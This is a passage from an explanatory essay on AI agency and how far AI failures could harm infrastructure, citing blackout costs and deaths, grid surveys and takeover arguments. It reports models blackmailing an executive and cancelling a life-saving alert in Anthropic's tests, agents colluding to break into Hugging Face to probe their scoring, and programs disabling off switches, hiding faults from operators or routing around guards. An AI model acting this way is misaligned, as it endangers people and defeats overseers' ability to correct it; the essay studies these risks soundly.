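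Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this. The two figures swap, and an agent would go left. If instead the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four, an agent should again set off to the left, this time in order to slide right. A mouse that just ran towards the smell of cheese would pass the first test but fail the second. Several changes of this kind can therefore distinguish a system that responds to the effects of its actions from one that follows a good rule of thumb.

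A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone had rewired the heater to cool. A chess program that searches ahead is an agent within chess, because it would change its moves if the rules changed, for example by giving away its queen if new rules made that worthwhile. A chess network that has finished training and chooses moves without searching would keep playing as if the rules were the same, so it is not an agent by this definition, even though it might beat nearly everyone at ordinary chess.

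Kenton and colleagues note, however, that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewired heater. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* therefore does adapt. The same holds for many systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm strengthens those that earn a reward. The finished program may be fixed, but training would have produced a different one under different conditions. Pump software that cannot get around the operators' overrides today might therefore get around them after an update, if its developer retrains it on records in which overrides lowered its score.

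The paper also shows how a safety analysis can miss agency. Earlier researchers had worried that a system recommending articles or videos would push people towards extreme views, because people with such views click more predictably. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks, so that changing anyone's mind would not increase its reward. But by the test of changed effects, the system still steers its users if the user model is built from past data about real people, as it usually is. Those data include how people changed after seeing recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks and the system would learn to recommend different things.

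None of this involves subjective experience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same definition and calls the property *functional agency* to distinguish it from agency that requires an inner life.

### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi thinks some digital systems are agents, despite having written in The New York Review of Books that digital systems are no cleverer than a toaster. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that ChatGPT and similar systems can act successfully without needing to understand. He contrasts them with a sea wave, which changes the beach but cannot learn to change it better. By that comparison, an ordinary thermostat is closer to the wave, and a chess program that improves by playing against itself is an agent.

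In 2023 Floridi pointed out that ChatGPT failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Newer models do far harder things, but his position does not depend on such failures. A later lecture abstract, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, still describes AI systems as solving problems and shaping outcomes without understanding or intention. It proposes that people stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. Most of the disagreement with Floridi is over the word "intelligence". Today's models have a good deal of it in the sense of finding effective means to ends across varied tasks. Floridi may be right that they don't understand what they are doing, but a system without that understanding could still cut off a city's water.

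The intentional stance works quite well on a language-model agent. People who use one expect it to try another command when the first returns an error, and it usually does. The stance is less reliable here than with a chess program, because a few words in the instructions can change the goal the agent seems to pursue.

When such a system completes a long task, describing it as an agent also works better than describing it as a device, since the mechanical description would consist of billions of numbers. The advantage is less clear in a short exchange, because "it produces the sort of text that usually comes next" is a short description too and may predict the behaviour equally well.

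To apply the test of changed effects, a tester could swap what two commands do, so that "archive" deletes a file and "delete" archives it, and tell the agent about the swap. The model's weights are fixed, like those of the trained chess network, but the agent reads the results of its commands and can change its plan during the task. It may well start using "delete" to archive files and "archive" to delete them. If it does, it has agency in the sense that matters here, at least for that task.

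Some philosophers would still not call such a system an agent. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, a reply to Floridi, proposes calling something an agent only if things can be *up to* it. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* argues that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid limits of objectives that people programmed in advance, although it allows that future machines could have limited moral agency without consciousness. These standards are reasonable for deciding whom to blame, but they are less useful for predicting what a system will do when somebody blocks its way, because a program can look for another route to an objective no matter who chose it.

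### What changes when the system can choose

Agency adds to the danger mainly because the system can search for another way to reach its goal when people block the first, as the cut-out switches blocked MCAS. Safeguards built around one known failure, such as a lock on one valve, then protect less than their designers expect.

Agency can also make a system *persistent*, meaning that it keeps pursuing the same goal while changing its methods. If it has some form of memory, it can return to the task after an interruption. A system can repeat an action without agency, as MCAS did.

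An AI system may also sometimes conceal what it is doing. Grey and Segerie count a system as deceptive when its outputs do not match its internal representations and the mismatch gains it some advantage, so merely surprising people does not qualify. It can do this without shame or malice. If operators step in whenever their screens show low water pressure, a program that ranks plans by their results may favor a plan that keeps the displayed pressure normal. Hiding the low pressure would help the plan succeed, unlike the failure of FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003, which was an accident.

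The time to stop in the damage estimate then depends partly on the system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators need five minutes to notice a problem and five more to close each route by which the software can keep the pumps off. If the software has one route and no agency, they stop it in 10 minutes. If it finds three more routes, one after another, they need 25 minutes. If it also hides the problem for an hour first, they need 85. Once the system reacts to the operators, they cannot work out the time to stop from their own reaction times alone.

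Agency can also reduce harm. A grid controller with agency would reverse its signals if it found that someone had crossed its wires. An agent with the right aim might keep a hospital supplied in a way that no engineer had planned for. Whether agency is desirable therefore depends heavily on the agent's aim, which is hard to check.

### Why a program might avoid being switched off

The best-known argument about agency and danger concerns the off switch. Suppose a program ranks its plans only by their chance of completing a task. It has a 90 per cent chance of success if left running, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the operators will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent. Disabling the switch removes the risk of a shutdown but takes effort, which lowers the chance of success from 90 per cent to, say, 80 per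 cent. That is still higher than 63 per cent, so the program disables the switch, although its calculation includes no fear or wish to exist.

The argument hardly depends on the task. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, calls the general claim the Instrumental Convergence Thesis and traces it to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. The thesis is that certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. A system built to prove mathematical theorems, for example, could use money to hire assistants or rent computers. The review notes that the argument doesn't assume consciousness or humanlike desires.

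A program could have a goal of this kind without its developers intending it. Developers trained one system to win a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to gather apples and pick up shields for protection from attacking monsters. When researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields. This second system learned the wrong goal from a reasonable reward, whereas the reward in the boat race was itself flawed.

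The argument about shutdown does not hold for every goal, since some goals give a program no reason to resist. A program whose goal is to do nothing, for example, loses little when it stops. Designers might also score a shutdown as an acceptable outcome, so that the program gains nothing by disabling the switch, but the right score is hard to set. If being switched off scores too low, the program still resists, and if it scores too high, the program has a reason to get itself switched off.

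The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that the argument is about goals in general, when only the goals of real systems matter. People choose the training methods and the data, so those goals will hardly be random. He also suspects that the thesis seems plausible because we imagine that machines are like us. Dmitri Gallow examined each proposed subgoal and found that only some are plausibly useful for many goals. But Bales and colleagues point out that his negative results assume a system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, which is the same weakness Goertzel found in the argument for the thesis.

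Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different doubt. They accept that a system could be very good at finding ways to achieve almost any goal. But they argue that a system able to threaten humanity would also need to be able to reflect on its goals, and would then be likely to revise the foolish or cruel ones. Bales and colleagues answer that history includes people who threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

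Some authors also argue that any sufficiently advanced system must act as if it were maximising a single score, because otherwise others could exploit its inconsistent choices. Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales reply that a system can avoid exploitation without acting this way.

These objections weaken the claim that nearly every advanced system will resist shutdown. They do much less to weaken the more modest claim that a goal-directed system *can* have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it one. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems act on such reasons.

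### Blackmail and a cancelled alert

In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model acted as an agent with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, it read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

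A more extreme scenario put the model in control of a safety function. The executive was trapped in a server room with dangerous oxygen and temperature levels. An automatic alert would bring the emergency services, but the model could cancel alerts, an ability the company meant for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, which left the executive to die in the scenario. The researchers called this setup extremely contrived.

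The case for treating this as agency comes from comparing versions of the same scenario. In another scenario, about leaking secret documents, the researchers removed the conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, and almost all the leaking stopped. This result fits a system that acts on expected effects better than one with a general tendency to misbehave. Direct instructions against the harmful behaviour reduced it but did not end it.

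The tests are weaker evidence about how often this would happen outside a laboratory. The researchers had closed off most of the harmless options and placed the useful secret next to the threat. They acknowledged that a model might treat such a conspicuous detail as something it was supposed to use, and wrote that they knew of no case in real use. The models tested are now more than a year old, and later ones may behave better or be better at recognising a test.

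The harm also required little skill, since cancelling the alert took one command. A faulty relay could have blocked the same alert. Requiring a person's approval before any program could cancel an emergency call would have prevented both failures.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

A year later, AI agents affected systems outside the laboratory. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their abilities in computer security, agents entered the systems of Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

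METR examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers. If that is right, their aim was Samuel's "subsidiary intention" on a large scale. People had given the agents a task with a score, and finding out about the score was a means to it. The agents did not have to be hostile towards Hugging Face to harm it.

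By most of the standards above, this was agency. We can predict the agents' behavior far better by asking what would raise their score than by looking for a fixed rule. They also used methods that were not part of their task. About 500 agents did not take part, which suggests that the outcome depended on circumstances, such as which messages an agent had read, as well as on anything built into all of them. Testers could settle the question by changing how the scoring works and seeing whether similar agents stop pursuing the same target, but nobody has published such an experiment.

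The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's report, the company didn't discover until 20 July, a week after it ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. The delay doesn't prove that the agents hid anything, since people are slow to suspect an experiment they believe is sealed.

### Playing a role

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds give a fuller version of Melanie Mitchell's suggestion that language models may be role-playing the rogue machines in their training data. On their account, a chatbot plays a character that suits the conversation so far, and it may keep several possible characters open at once. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has usually picked one, but a model may not have. If someone regenerates its final answer,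 it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies.

If so, a model that blackmails an executive may be continuing a story about an AI system that wants to survive, without having any lasting wish to survive itself. The apparent wish would then disappear if the story changed.

A related criticism is aimed at the researchers who study AI behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had grown close to their animals reported remarkable conversations, but later analysis suggested that much of the signing copied the trainers. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same habits in work on AI, including striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, and words that assume a mind. Anthropic's summary,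 as reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), uses such words when it attributes the models' conduct to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and states that they "intentionally" chose harmful actions.

The criticism is fair about the language and many of the anecdotes. It is weaker where researchers used a control, as in the comparison with and without a conflict of goals. Another result from the blackmail test is evidence against the simplest role-play explanation, that the model was only giving the testers the drama they seemed to want. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, against about 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If it had only been trying to please the testers, it should have blackmailed more often when it stated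 that it was being tested. The result does not rule out role play, because a model playing a part could also state that the situation is real.

Shanahan and his co-authors thought that an AI's actions can be dangerous even if it is only playing a character. They wrote that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat, if it had the means. A program that cancels an emergency call while playing a character still stops the caller from getting help through that call.

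Whether the system is playing a role or pursuing a stable goal matters more for what happens next. An operator might end a role by changing the setting, for instance by telling the system that the exercise is over. A system with a stable goal may just plan around that message. It would also keep working towards the goal through a long plan, whereas a system playing a role might drop it halfway. Researchers can distinguish the two to some extent by changing the tone of the story while keeping the effects of each action the same, then changing the effects while keeping the story. The system's behavior suggests a role if it changes with the story, and agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense if it changes with the effects.

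An operator cannot run that experiment during an emergency. It is safer to assume that the system will look for another route, because preparing for this unnecessarily usually does less harm than being unprepared when it happens.

### AI without goals

If agency is what makes a system search, persist and hide, developers could try to leave it out. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design that does this, called Scientist AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it. One part of the system would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would not choose actions to achieve goals in the world.

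In a waterworks, an engineer might ask such a system how likely a pumping plan is to leave any district dry within the next hour, then use the answer to decide whether to run the plan. Bengio and colleagues also want to use this kind of system as a guard on systems that act. When an agent proposed a command, the guard would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the command if the estimate was above a limit people had set.

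The main objection is that a company whose staff must read an AI's answer, decide what to do and then do it will be slower than a competitor whose software does all of this. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and added that systems which choose their own experiments and computations may also learn better. Joe Carlsmith, whose account of how AI might take power relies on goal-directed planning, argues that systems with goals are well suited to complex tasks, and that goals might emerge in training without anyone intending them. Eric Drexler disagrees and thinks developers can and should build very capable AI as a set of services without goals of this kind.

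The evidence so far supports the objection about demand. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT internet access and other abilities so that it could act as an assistant, and language-model agents have since become ordinary commercial products. This shows that users like agents, but not that every job needs one. A utility can refuse to buy an agent for its control room even if its marketing department uses several.

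A technical difficulty may be more serious. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which one component, the critic, only predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action the critic rates highest. A diagram that treats the actor as machinery can make it look as if nothing in the system is trying to influence its surroundings, although the actor and critic together plainly are. Scientist AI could become the critic in such a pair if someone wrote a short program that queried it for the command that would best achieve a goal and then ran that command.

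Using it as a guard avoids part of the problem of demand, because companies could keep their agents and add the guard. But an agent would then search for ways around the guard's refusals, as it would with any other obstacle. The guard would have to recognise harm in the plans the agent was most likely to find, including plans in which each command looked harmless on its own.

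## How far the harm could go

An agent that gets past its safeguards can do damage only through the equipment, accounts or people it can reach. The same is true of a faulty relay or a bad forecast. The worst harm software could do to a society therefore depends heavily on what people have already connected it to.

### What AI controls today

Ordinary software with fixed rules runs most of a modern power grid. Learned models and language-model agents control much less and are mostly used for advice. A model predicts tomorrow's demand or recommends a repair, and a person decides what to do. The model has direct control only if its output goes to the equipment without anyone approving it.

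*AI for the Grid*, a September 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys of grid operators. Seventy per cent used AI to manage and plan their assets, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. For critical decisions, they preferred to keep AI in an advisory role. A demand forecast is also advice, so the share of operators that let AI switch equipment is probably well below 23 per cent.

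An AI that only gives advice can still cause harm. CSIS describes AI tools that raise the permitted load on a power line when wind cools it and lower the limit on hot, still days. If a tool overestimated the wind, operators who followed it could overload the line, even though the AI sent no command. An operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect given the program control.

Direct control is likely to grow in *virtual power plants*, software that coordinates rooftop solar panels, car chargers and thermostats so they act together like a power station. Nobody can approve each adjustment to a million thermostats. According to CSIS, the US Department of Energy projects that virtual power plants could meet 10 to 20 per cent of peak demand by 2030. CISA and its partners report that manufacturers are also building AI into industrial equipment, and that some of it may need an internet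 connection to work. A utility may therefore have more AI in its control loops than it realises. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask what AI a device contains and to keep the ability to disable it.

The same guidance covers dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals, so a waterworks should be as cautious with a model that adjusts its pumps as a utility is with one that switches power lines. Road transport has given AI more control. Learned models steer and brake Waymo's taxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, though each car controls only itself. In aviation, the FAA's new AI system predicts problems, but human controllers still direct the aircraft.

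Nuclear command is the hardest area for outsiders to inspect. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are policy statements, and under either one, an officer in the loop could still be reading an AI's summary of the radar data.

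### Gartner's forecast for 2028

The consultancy Gartner (2026) expects a wrongly configured AI system to shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". Such a shutdown would result from bad instructions and would require no agency in the AI.

The forecast rests on Voster's judgement and a hypothetical example in which a predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. Gartner's press release gives no probability, count of past incidents or method. CybersecAsia noted that the warning did not come from a formal study with a fully disclosed method.

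The example assumes that power networks already rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, which is hard to reconcile with the survey figures CSIS reports. The forecast is also vague about what would count as a shutdown. If an AI error closed one port for an afternoon, Gartner could claim it was right, and a critic could reasonably disagree.

The mechanism is still believable. A wrong relay setting blacked out some Scottish customers in 2019, and a badly configured router helped to ground flights across the United States. Voster adds that there is reason to expect more trouble with AI, because even developers cannot always predict how a small configuration change will affect an opaque model. The forecast is therefore a reasonable guess about a kind of failure that ordinary software has already produced, but little evidence supports its date or level of confidence.

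Gartner recommends a "kill-switch" that only authorised operators can use, and testing changes on a *digital twin*, a full-scale simulation of the system, before making them. The kill-switch helps only if something else can run the service afterwards. Turning off the controller that balances a grid, with nothing to replace it, could itself cause a blackout.

### The size of a large blackout

Matthew van der Merwe estimated that attackers would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. His estimate appears in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

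The scenario amounts to 700 million person-days without power, at about $143 each. The 2003 blackout gives a rough check. It cost the US an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, or $80 to $200 for each of the 50 million people affected in the US and Canada, most of whom had power again within two days. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the scenario's cost per person-day is not wildly wrong.

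GovAI estimates that the scenario would be about 10,000 times larger than any cyberattack on a grid so far. The best-known attack, in Ukraine in December 2015, cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. That is at most about 56,000 customer-days, which fits GovAI's comparison. An older scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London would affect a similar number of people, 93 million in fifteen states and the District of Columbia according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Insurance Journal reported that losses in that scenario could be as much as a trillion dollars, ten times GovAI's figure. Cost estimates on this scale depend heavily on how long the power stays off and which indirect losses the analyst counts.

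Van der Merwe looked at two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascade and then keep restarting it. In both cases, he found that the difficulty was coordinating different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical step. He thought a $10 billion attack would be much easier.

Attackers have to enter a hundred substations separately, but a fault in software the substations share, such as a bad update from a common supplier, could reach them all in the same hour. GovAI's conclusion about attackers is therefore only limited reassurance about accidents, although in an accident there would be no attacker to restart the cascade.

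Deaths from a blackout are harder to count than financial losses, because death certificates rarely record the power cut. New York City's health department attributed six deaths to the 2003 blackout, mostly from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Simply Statistics' *The power of power* (2012). Anderson and Bell (2012) instead compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected from 1987 to 2005 records, adjusted for weather and season. They found that accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent and deaths from disease by 25 per cent, or about 90 extra deaths in total. Researchers have suggested that stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies contributed, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*.

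On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Officials confirmed eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over that day and the next two, with a 95 per cent range of 28 to 300. Women over 84 accounted for more than half of them. The paper found no clear increase in Portugal. It also found none in Spain over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar estimate of 147 for Spain, but its range ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more.

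These figures allow a crude estimate for a much longer blackout. About 8 million people lived in New York in 2003, so 90 deaths is roughly 11 per million. At that daily rate, a seven-day blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 7,900. The real number could be far higher, because the seventh day would probably be much worse than the first as backup generators ran out of fuel and water pumps stopped. It could also be lower in mild weather, as the Iberian figures suggest. The estimate is about 100,000 times smaller than the number of people in a tenth of humanity, the scale of harm that Grey and Segerie call catastrophic. If the estimate were a hundred times too low, the real number would still be about 1,000 times smaller.

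### What usually limits the harm

Most failures of this kind end because people can repair what went wrong. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had power again within five hours, and the country had recovered about 99 per cent of its electricity demand by seven the next morning. Johansmeyer (2025) argues that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible too, and found no significant civil unrest in the blackouts he compared. Public order usually holds during a blackout, though New Yorkers looted shops on a large scale during the one in 1977.

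Fallbacks reduce the harm in the meantime. A hospital has generators, and a railway can run fewer trains under simpler rules. CISA and its partners want operators to plan in advance how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails.

Variety among systems also limits harm. When Spain lost power in April 2025, neighbouring grids in France and Morocco kept running and supplied power that helped it restart. At Knight Capital, the seven servers with the right code traded normally until engineers removed that code. A fault in one company's software usually doesn't affect its competitors' software.

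The fourth limit is that a faulty program does not resist correction. This is easy to overlook because no engineer had to design it. When L3Harris blocked two sites, the flood of messages stopped, and no router tried another way onto the network. The time to stop in the damage formula therefore depends on how quickly people find the fault and whether they can still reach the controls.

### Shared faults and slow repairs

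Each of these limits can fail, and variety can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose a waterworks has three controllers, any one of which can run the pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Now suppose 5 per cent of each controller's failures come from something all three share, such as their software, and so disable all three at once. The chance of losing all three is then at least 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times higher, and adding a fourth controller of the same make would hardly reduce it.

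On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks and hospitals all lost machines, although they had little in common except a supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some airlines needed days to recover. AI could increase dependence on shared suppliers if utilities, railways and hospitals all buy services built on the same few models.

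A failure in one sector can also spread to others that depend on it. When a fire at a substation cut power to much of San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and some Waymo taxis stopped at junctions. The cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this. That safeguard, which worked well for single cars, worked badly when hundreds sent requests at once.

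Recovery takes much longer when a failure breaks machinery than when it crashes a program that can be restarted. Large power transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers build most of them to order, and delivery often takes more than a year. CFR mentions a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages. Software alone can do physical damage. In a 2007 US government test called Aurora, researchers wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands that repeatedly reconnected it to a grid while it was out of step.

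Protective equipment normally prevents damage like this, and a grid that disconnects itself early usually survives in good condition. So a blackout lasting months would probably require both a bad command and failed protection at many sites. That is much less likely than an ordinary blackout, unless the same software issues the commands and controls the protection.

### Skills that fade

Manual control is a fallback only if somebody knows how to use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, yet expect the same people to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators are out of practice, and the problems they face are harder than routine work because the automation handles the easy cases. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone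 to step in, may require the most investment in operator training.

After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, which is a large part of why the power was back within six hours. A company that had removed its manual switches, or no longer employed people who knew how to use them, would have had to wait until its computers were working again.

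CISA and its partners expect AI to make this problem worse, because staff who rely on it may lose the skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check an AI's output against other sources, including their own senses and separate temperature or vibration sensors. The training costs money every year and has no visible benefit until it is needed, so it is an obvious candidate for budget cuts.

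### False warnings of a nuclear attack

Even long blackouts fall far short of catastrophe as Grey and Segerie use the term. Nuclear weapons are the clearest way a program without goals could come near it.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

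The warning system did not control any missiles. It could do harm only if people believed its warnings, and that night Petrov did not. How close the world came to war is uncertain, since his superiors would also have had to believe the warning and the Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. But if the system had been able to launch missiles itself, its designers' mistake about clouds might have been enough to start a war, without the system having to want one or even be very complicated.

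A learned model might have done better than the satellites' software if its training data had included sunlight at that angle. If not, it could have made the same mistake, perhaps with more confidence. In either case, the main difficulty is how little time there is to stop the harm. A missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it after launch, so repairing the system or switching it off at that point wouldn't help.

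In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could lead to more than five billion deaths from famine, as smoke blocked sunlight and crops failed. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would rise and how long it would last, but even a much smaller death toll would exceed a tenth of the world's population. This supports the claim that large harm does not require agency in the program itself. People would still have to supply the weapons and the plans for using them, and either give a simple program the authority to launch or believe its warnings without checking them.

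### Harms that worsen each other

In 2025, Adam Bales, who also worked on the review of catastrophic risk discussed earlier, proposed a less dramatic route to catastrophe, which he called a *polycrisis*. In a polycrisis, AI contributes to several separate harms that would not be catastrophic alone, but that make each other worse until together they amount to a catastrophe.

The usual limits on harm each depend on something outside the damaged system, such as spare crews, working phones or public trust, and a polycrisis, in which several crises make each other worse, uses these up. For example, if a long blackout and a flood of convincing false messages happen in the same week, people may ignore a real evacuation order because they have already seen fake ones. Hospitals fill up as their fuel runs low, and a government that would normally borrow money and send help may be dealing with a banking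 failure at the same time.

The model's advantage is that it doesn't require a single powerful machine, or a machine with any aims, but it is difficult to test. Almost any set of problems could interact in a damaging way, and societies have survived overlapping wars, epidemics and depressions. Supporters would have to show which connections between problems are strong enough to overcome a society's ability to recover, and there is little evidence so far on how strong they must be.

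### The dispute over extinction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known detailed argument that AI could end humanity's control of its future. It concerns systems with three properties. They have *advanced capability*, meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering and persuasion. They have *agency*, meaning that they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans to reach objectives. And they have *strategic awareness*, meaning that this model accurately represents what they would gain by acquiring power over people. The argument covers only systems with agency because a system without it would have no use for power.

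In a report he finished in 2021, Carlsmith divided the argument into steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
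| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The numbers are his judgements, but they let readers see where other people disagree.

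One reply accepts that planning and strategic awareness are necessary but denies that the AI has to supply them. A person could do the planning, and a very capable system with no aims of its own could carry out the steps. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, worked roughly like this: the worm was sophisticated, but people had chosen the target, gathered the intelligence and decided when to use it. A government or a small group with a far more capable tool might take control of a country, or of many. This reply does not dispute any of Carlsmith's steps. It adds a second route to the same result, which might become possible sooner because it requires less of the AI.

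A defender of Carlsmith could answer that the person and the tool together have all three properties, so agency was necessary after all. That is correct. The person supplies the agency that the AI lacks, so this is a case of misuse and provides little evidence about how much harm a system without agency, such as a pump controller, could do by itself. The distinction also matters for prevention, because police and intelligence services have experience with dangerous people, who need to communicate, buy things and sleep, and one person can direct only so many systems at once. None of this would restrain a machine that did its own planning.

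In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the step from serious damage to human extinction. They concede that AI could kill millions by accident if someone built it into nuclear strike systems, and they think flawed, fairly unintelligent AI is the more likely cause. But they consider extinction caused by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely.

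They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment. AI does not compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It could do without us only if machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each major step towards such an economy. Hunting us would require control of weapons of mass destruction, and people could intervene there too. AI's effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build.

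Physical dependence is a strong argument, at least against a sudden takeover, because a program that destroyed the grid would lose its own power supply. The essay also expects a superintelligence to recognise its dependence and preserve humanity, but this protects people only from a system intelligent enough to understand the situation. The Soviet satellites' software could not recognise that a nuclear war would destroy it. The checkpoints work only if people notice them and are willing to stop. A company that automates one more factory will think about the savings rather than the checkpoint, and a system with strategic awareness would have reason to behave well until it had passed the last one.

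The outcome Carlsmith describes also differs from extinction, because people can lose power permanently without dying. Rulers have often depended on the labour of those they controlled, and a machine that needed people to mine its copper could likewise take every important decision away from them. The Noema essay's argument is therefore stronger against extinction than it would be against disempowerment.

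The essay compares worry about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny chance of hell outweigh everything else. That criticism is fair when someone multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but it doesn't apply to Carlsmith, who puts the probability at 5 per cent. Someone who thinks his figure is far too high has to say which step of his estimate is wrong.

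In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capabilities from its power over the world, and argue that people and institutions decide how much power to grant. They doubt that companies have strong incentives to deploy systems they cannot control, since such systems would be bad products, and they expect industries where mistakes kill people to adopt AI slowly. They therefore disagree with Carlsmith mainly about deployment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers practical advice based on a similar idea. It recommends managing where a system is used, how it can affect the world, and what permissions it has, and asking in particular whether a failure in that setting could cascade.

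The figures from grid operators support Narayanan and Kapoor. Utilities have had capable forecasting models for years and still mostly use them only for advice. Their argument is weaker where one competitor's choice puts pressure on the others, as it might between two armies that each fear the other will react faster. It is weaker still for agents that can break into computers. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, although nobody there had granted them any authority. A water company can decide not to connect an agent to its pumps, but someone else's agent may still reach them if the company's passwords are weak.

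## Being governed by systems that do not understand
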